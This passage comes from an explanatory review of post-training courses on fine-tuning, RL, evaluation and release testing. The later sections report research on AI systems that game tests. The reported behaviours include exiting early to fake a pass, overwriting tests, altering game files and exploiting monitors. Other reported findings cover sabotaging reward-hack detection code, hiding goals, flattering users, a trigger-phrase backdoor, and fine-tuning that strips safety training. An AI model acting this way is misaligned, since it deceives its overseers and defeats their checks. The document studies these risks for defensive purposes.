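4. The agent writes two replies to each prompt and the judge picks the safer one. These choices train a reward model, which scores the agent's replies in RL.

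The last step is RL from AI feedback (RLAIF). It works like RLHF, except that an LLM makes the comparisons.

The outline matches Anthropic's original paper except in two ways. In the paper, the model criticized and revised its own responses, so the first stage needed no separate judge. Anthropic also kept human comparisons for helpfulness and used AI feedback only for harmlessness. Anthropic therefore describes the method in its summary as partly replacing RLHF.

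The learner's notes also overstate the results. They describe the trained model as much less harmful than models without this training and equally helpful. *Toward Safer, More Helpful Models*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the paper, gives these approximate scores:

| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | 120 | 110 |
| RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness | 0 | 100 |
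| RLHF for helpfulness only | −50 | 145 |

These are Elo ratings, as in chess, so only the gaps between them matter. A gap of 35 points means raters would choose the helpfulness-only model about 55% of the time, possibly because it also helped with harmful requests. The Constitutional AI model was therefore only slightly less helpful, and it did better on both measures than ordinary RLHF aimed at the same two goals.

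The main advantage for the support agent is that a company can read and edit the rules, but the result still depends on how well the judge applies them. A rule against requesting sensitive data is fairly clear, yet a judge might not catch an agent asking for the last four digits of the number.

### Why combine fine-tuning with RL?

Zhou argues that the best models need both methods because their weaknesses differ. Fine-tuning trains a model only on examples of good behavior, so the model may still behave badly on prompts unlike those examples. The model can also blend conflicting examples. If half the training answers about golden retrievers are encyclopedic and half are chatty, it may write an awkward mixture.

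RL can go beyond the examples, but it needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. To test how far RL could go alone, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model without fine-tuning. R1-Zero learned to reason well, but it mixed English and Chinese in its answers, which made it hard to use. Zhou therefore recommends a little fine-tuning to teach the format and basic behavior, then repeated rounds of RL. Some developers alternate between the two several times.

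The choice also depends on whether examples or scores are easier to produce. A program can generate endless math problems and check the answers, which suits RL. A company's writing style is hard to score, but thousands of past support conversations may already provide examples of it. Zhou advises teams to use fine-tuning alone if they only want a model to behave in a certain way.

Rejection sampling combines elements of both methods. In Zhou's example, a model writes a Python function 64 times, 40 versions pass the tests, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the 10 cleanest. This makes the model produce its best work more often, but it can't help with a problem that the model never solves.

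Zhou also claims that RL has an advantage in safety. The 2025 course uses fine-tuning to teach models to refuse certain requests, such as a request to write a computer virus or a geography question put to a banking assistant. In her article, she points out that a few hundred fixed examples can't cover all the ways people ask for harmful things. With RL, a model can practice on hostile prompts and receive rewards for handling them well.

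Part of that advantage comes from the prompts, not from RL. A developer could collect the same hostile prompts, write good answers to them and fine-tune the model on those, as the first half of Constitutional AI does. RL adds feedback on the model's own attempts, including the bad ones, which could well help with requests that the training didn't include.

Research from 2026 supports using RL, but not the idea that fixed examples fail on unfamiliar cases. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports training versions of its Claude models on LLM-written documents in line with its constitution, on example answers to difficult questions, and with RL in varied environments. All three methods reduced misbehavior in "honeypots", test situations that tempt a model to misbehave and that differed from the training data. Training on good examples can evidently carry over to new situations, and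 RL can improve the results further.

These tests measured how a model behaves when tempted, not how it responds to a user's harmful request. To test Zhou's claim directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same hostile prompts, one by fine-tuning and the other by RL, and then compare how they respond to new kinds of attack.

### Can companies do RL themselves?

In the March 2026 O'Reilly podcast, host Ben Lorica asked Zhou when ordinary enterprises would be able to do RL themselves. She answered "this year" and agreed that tools would let them do it without their own RL specialists. Earlier in the conversation she had been more cautious, saying that few services supported RL and that Tinker, a training service from the startup Thinking Machines, had opened large-scale post-training to university researchers but perhaps wasn't ready for enterprises.

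Companies had some access to RL well before her forecast. In December 2024, OpenAI was expanding a trial of reinforcement fine-tuning for outside customers. Interconnects' *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses* described this as a sign that RL had become more dependable. A year earlier, AI labs were reportedly starting several copies of a training run and keeping the ones that didn't crash.

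By early December 2026, the forecast remained unconfirmed. The fact that a service is on sale doesn't show that ordinary companies can use it successfully, and Z.ai's change of algorithm in June shows that even specialists were still revising their methods for long tasks. A service could choose the algorithm for its customers, but they would still have to decide what counts as a good answer in their business. In the podcast, Zhou makes a more practical suggestion that companies write down the tasks they care about, build ways to grade them and design environments for practicing them. They can then give these to a model developer or a training service, which would do the RL for them.

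## What do the courses teach about evaluation, safety and deployment?

Zhou calls evaluation a "North Star" because a team can use the results to direct the next round of training, as well as to judge how good the model is today. In the opening conversation of the 2025 course, she tells Ng that most of the effort should go into evaluation. The evaluation module has eight videos totaling about 39 minutes, according to the lesson list on the page for *Conversation between Sharon Zhou and Andrew Ng* (2025).

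### Error analysis

Between rounds of training, the developer tests the model, groups similar wrong answers, and works out what caused each group. The developer then changes the training data or the reward and trains again. Ng says this can feel less exciting than trying things at random, but that both frontier labs and ordinary companies get their results this way.

An example in *Key Components to Making Fine-tuning and RL Work* shows why the diagnosis matters. A fine-tuned model correctly names Paris as the capital of France, but when the user then asks "what about Spain?", it replies that Spain is a European country. Its training examples were all single questions, so it never learned to use the earlier part of a conversation. Adding thousands more single questions about capitals would not have helped. Zhou instead puts the earlier exchange into the input of some examples. After training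 on follow-ups about Spain and Germany, the model can handle one about China.

Ng and Zhou consider error analysis one of the hardest jobs to automate, since it consists of finding what AI can't do yet. That argument is weak, because a model that fails at a task may still recognize the failure when given the right answer, and a different model can sort the mistakes. The 2024 course already had Llama 3 grade some of its own SQL results.

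### How far to trust a score

Small tests give very rough scores, as the 2024 course's 20-question test showed. A customer support model that is right only 80% of the time would still answer at least 19 of 20 questions correctly in about one test in 14. More questions narrow the range:

| Correct answers | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| 190 of 200 | 95% | 91% to 97% |
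| 1,900 of 2,000 | 95% | 94% to 96% |

Ng describes teams that spend weeks working on the prompt and raise accuracy only from 95.5% to 95.7%. That is two more correct answers per thousand questions, so a team with a few hundred test questions couldn't tell the gain from chance.

RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from Nathan Lambert's course, covers contamination and gaming, two problems with scores besides this variance. Contamination means that test questions have leaked into the training data, as they did in the 2024 course's text-to-SQL example. Error analysis makes this more likely, because a developer who writes new training examples in response to test failures gradually trains the model for that test. The usual protection is a second set of questions that the developer doesn't use until the end.

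### Reward hacking

Gaming the score is a particular danger in RL, because training favors whatever raises it. The RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* relates the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a target. For instance, friendly replies often contain a greeting, so a judge model may give greetings high scores. Enough training on those scores can produce the reply in Zhou's example, which only repeats "hello".

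She gives a more realistic case in *RL promotion rules (go no go)*. A model has to help debug a search service that keeps returning server errors. The reward model passes its answer as relevant and fluent, and the code compiles and passes its tests. But the answer doesn't state which version of the software it needs, and it uses a function that the latest version has deprecated. Only a separate version check catches the mistake. After more post-training, the model states the version and passes every check.

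The example supports using several kinds of check, because each kind misses some problems. It also shows the limit of this approach, since someone had to think to check the version.

Zhou also has developers freeze the test environment, including any documents the model retrieves, so that running the same test twice gives identical results and any change in the score comes from the model. In the O'Reilly podcast, she recommends grading an RL model at every step to catch cheating. The course has separate lessons on reward hacking and on monitoring RL updates. In the release lesson, she warns that developers don't always catch every reward hack before they deploy a model.

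### From training to release

The evaluation module ends with red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its failures before users do. The lesson, "Red Teaming: Real world failures", lasts four minutes, enough to introduce the idea but hardly enough to teach someone how to plan a thorough attack. Elsewhere in the course, Zhou describes a real failure from the launch of an Amazon shopping assistant, when someone asked it to write the code for a to-do list instead of asking about a product. She says training the model on examples of refusals easily mitigates this.

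The release lesson is more detailed. Zhou divides the test into "slices", each covering a task or behavior that matters, and sets a go/no-go rule for each. Her example combines tasks from across the course, and she jokes that it would make a very strange model:

| Slice | Rule for moving to staging |
|---|---|
| Overall quality | Reach a minimum score |
| Advice on headaches; debugging the search service | Do no worse than before |
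| Safety | Stay within a strict cap |
| Format and math | Pass at a set level, taking the confidence interval into account |
| Division | Improve meaningfully |
| Use of tools | Stay within a set range |
| Efficiency | Meet the cost limits |

Scoring each slice of a test set separately reveals damage that an average can hide. If 50 of 1,000 test questions concern safety and the model gets ten more of them wrong, its overall score falls by only one percentage point, and small gains elsewhere could cancel that.

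However, each slice is a smaller test. A model that gives no unsafe answers to 100 prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. The rule against doing worse can also block a good model, because a model as capable as its predecessor may miss an extra question or two by chance. A team that follows Zhou's rules therefore needs large slices for the behaviors it cares about most.

A model that passes goes to staging, where the team compares it with the current one on real requests. Zhou suggests a shadow deployment, in which the new model answers copies of at least 5,000 requests over 24 hours but users don't see its answers. If people currently do the job, the team can compare the model with them instead. She also mentions canary traffic, which usually means showing the new model's answers to a small share of users. The team then uses a second set of rules to decide whether the model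 goes into production. Five thousand requests without a serious failure would suggest a serious failure rate below about 0.06%, provided that someone would have noticed a failure and that later requests resemble that day's.

Zhou says that a fine-tuned model is frozen at deployment, like ordinary software, while an RL model is less stable. This contrast is misleading, because the weights are just as fixed after RL unless the developer keeps training. More convincingly, she also warns that an RL model may have learned reward hacks that nobody has found.

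Once the model is in use, the team monitors it and uses the findings in the next round of training. The course spends about ten minutes on this, in lessons on monitoring and the "data-feedback flywheel". According to its description in *Fine-tuning & RL for LLMs*, it teaches feedback loops that use a company's own logs. A logged failure can become a new test question, or a training example once someone has written a better answer.

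User feedback needs the same care as any other reward. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company later explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with users, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery, which in Zhou's terms was a missing slice.

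### Zhou's view of safety

In her first article for O'Reilly, Zhou writes that pretraining doesn't teach a model which content is good or bad. Much of the text it learns from is toxic, biased or misleading, and harmless facts from different fields can become dangerous in combination. Post-training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a bioweapon, and to avoid producing toxic content that nobody asked for. It also teaches the model to express uncertainty, for example by saying it doesn't know or that the user should consult a doctor.

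Companies usually add a second layer of protection by using small, separate models to check whether a request is safe. These filters can still work when the main model's training has failed, but they can miss a harmful request that looks ordinary.

Zhou defines alignment as matching a model to human values and preferences, and says post-training is typically the main way to achieve it. In the conversation with Ng, she extends the idea to the preferences of a business. Those preferences can conflict with human values, and the training methods work equally well for either. A company can use them to teach its assistant to refuse dangerous requests or to steer customers towards products they don't need.

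She also thinks developers can train unwanted behavior out of a model. In the podcast, she recalls meeting someone who found it scary that threatening a model could get better results, and who wondered whether doing so was ethical if the model was frightened. Zhou replied that post-training could stop threats from improving the model's answers.

This is plausible as a claim about behavior. A developer could train the model on the same tasks with and without threats and reward it for answering equally well in both cases. But that doesn't settle the ethical worry. If a model could be frightened, this training would remove the visible reaction, and the developer still wouldn't know whether the fear remained.

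A lot of evidence supports Zhou's broader claim that developers can choose how a model behaves through the data and rewards they use. ChatGPT would not exist without this kind of training. But training often also changes behavior the developer wasn't trying to change.

### Fine-tuning that weakens safety

Qi and colleagues gave an early warning in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat, both of which had been through safety training, then gave them 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the researchers counted the share that got a 5:

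| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 7B Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents. The Alpaca result matters more for Zhou's learners because it shows that a developer with no bad intentions can also weaken a model's safety. Adding examples of refusals to the training data, much as Zhou teaches, reduced the harm but didn't fully restore the model's original safety. Both models are now obsolete, so the percentages don't apply to current ones. It is still worth repeating the safety tests after every round of fine-tuning, even when the new data look harmless.

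In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant added security holes without telling the user. The resulting model also gave misaligned answers in conversations unrelated to code, including dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none of the original model's. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions.

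When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the tuned model stayed well behaved on other subjects, so the insecure code alone didn't cause the misbehavior. One explanation is that the original data taught the model to act like an assistant that deceives people, and it carried that behavior beyond code.

In another version, the training data contained insecure code only when a certain trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. The model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal without it. A safety slice that didn't include the phrase would have missed the problem.

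### When reward hacking spreads

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) linked reward hacking to wider misbehavior. Researchers first trained a pretrained model on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as ending the program early with a signal that the testing software counted as success. They then trained the model with RL in real Anthropic coding environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

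After the model learned to cheat, it did worse on every measure of misalignment the researchers used. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about hiding them. Ordinary RLHF made it behave well in chat, but the misalignment persisted in some agentic tasks. A company that tested such a model only in chat could have mistaken it for a safe one.

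Later studies disagree about how often this happens:

- *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on harmless examples of cheating. The model went on to prefer graders who were likely to overlook poor answers, and when it played chess by computer, it altered the game's files to fake a victory.
- *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* follows Anthropic's method closely, using programming contest problems in place of the company's own environments. As the title suggests, it reports only part of the original effect.
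- Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a variety of coding tasks that allowed cheating. Both models learned to cheat and did so in new kinds of coding environment, but the researchers found almost no other misalignment.

Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks and a slight tendency to use them, without becoming generally malicious. Their experiment used only RL, while Anthropic's used a different model that had first been given text about cheating. Reward hacking therefore doesn't always lead to something worse, but it is still unclear why it sometimes does.

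Anthropic found three remedies for the misalignment. Developers can prevent the cheating, use more varied situations in safety training, or tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The last method, called inoculation prompting, reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. It probably worked because the model no longer learned to associate cheating with defying its developers.

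Inoculation prompting is less useful for stopping the cheating itself. *Steering RL Training* compares several remedies and finds that it gives modest protection against learning to reward hack, with results that vary widely between runs. Lowering the score of every response that a monitor flagged worked better than leaving those responses out of training. But when the monitor was inaccurate, the penalties also did more damage to the model's coding ability, and some models learned to exploit the monitor's flaws. A model can learn to game any monitor that affects its reward, which is a good reason to keep some checks out of training and use them only to decide whether to release the model.

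*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* extends such comparisons beyond code. In one of its two environments, Qwen3-4B can overwrite the tests that grade its programs. In the other, the model holds medical conversations and gets part of its reward for flattering the user.

### Which of these risks do the courses address?

The 2025 course addresses reward hacking as a threat to quality. Its strict cap on safety failures would probably catch the kind of damage that Qi and colleagues measured, because their models failed on openly harmful requests, which are easy to include in a test. Zhou's rules would be less likely to catch misbehavior that appears only after a trigger phrase or during agent tasks, unless the team added test slices for those cases.

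No lesson title mentions fine-tuning that weakens earlier safety training, or reward hacking that leads to wider misalignment. The lessons on red teaming and reward hacking could briefly cover either topic. The lecture slides wouldn't be enough to tell whether they do, because DeepLearning.AI warns on its slides page, *Post-training*, that the slides may contain errors and leave out topics.

The dates explain some of the gaps. The paper by Qi and colleagues appeared about two months after the 2023 course, and Anthropic's study of reward hacking came out a few weeks after the 2025 course. But *Emergent Misalignment* had been public for eight months when the 2025 course came out. It is relevant to anyone who fine-tunes a model on a narrow task, because testing only that task wouldn't reveal the misalignment.
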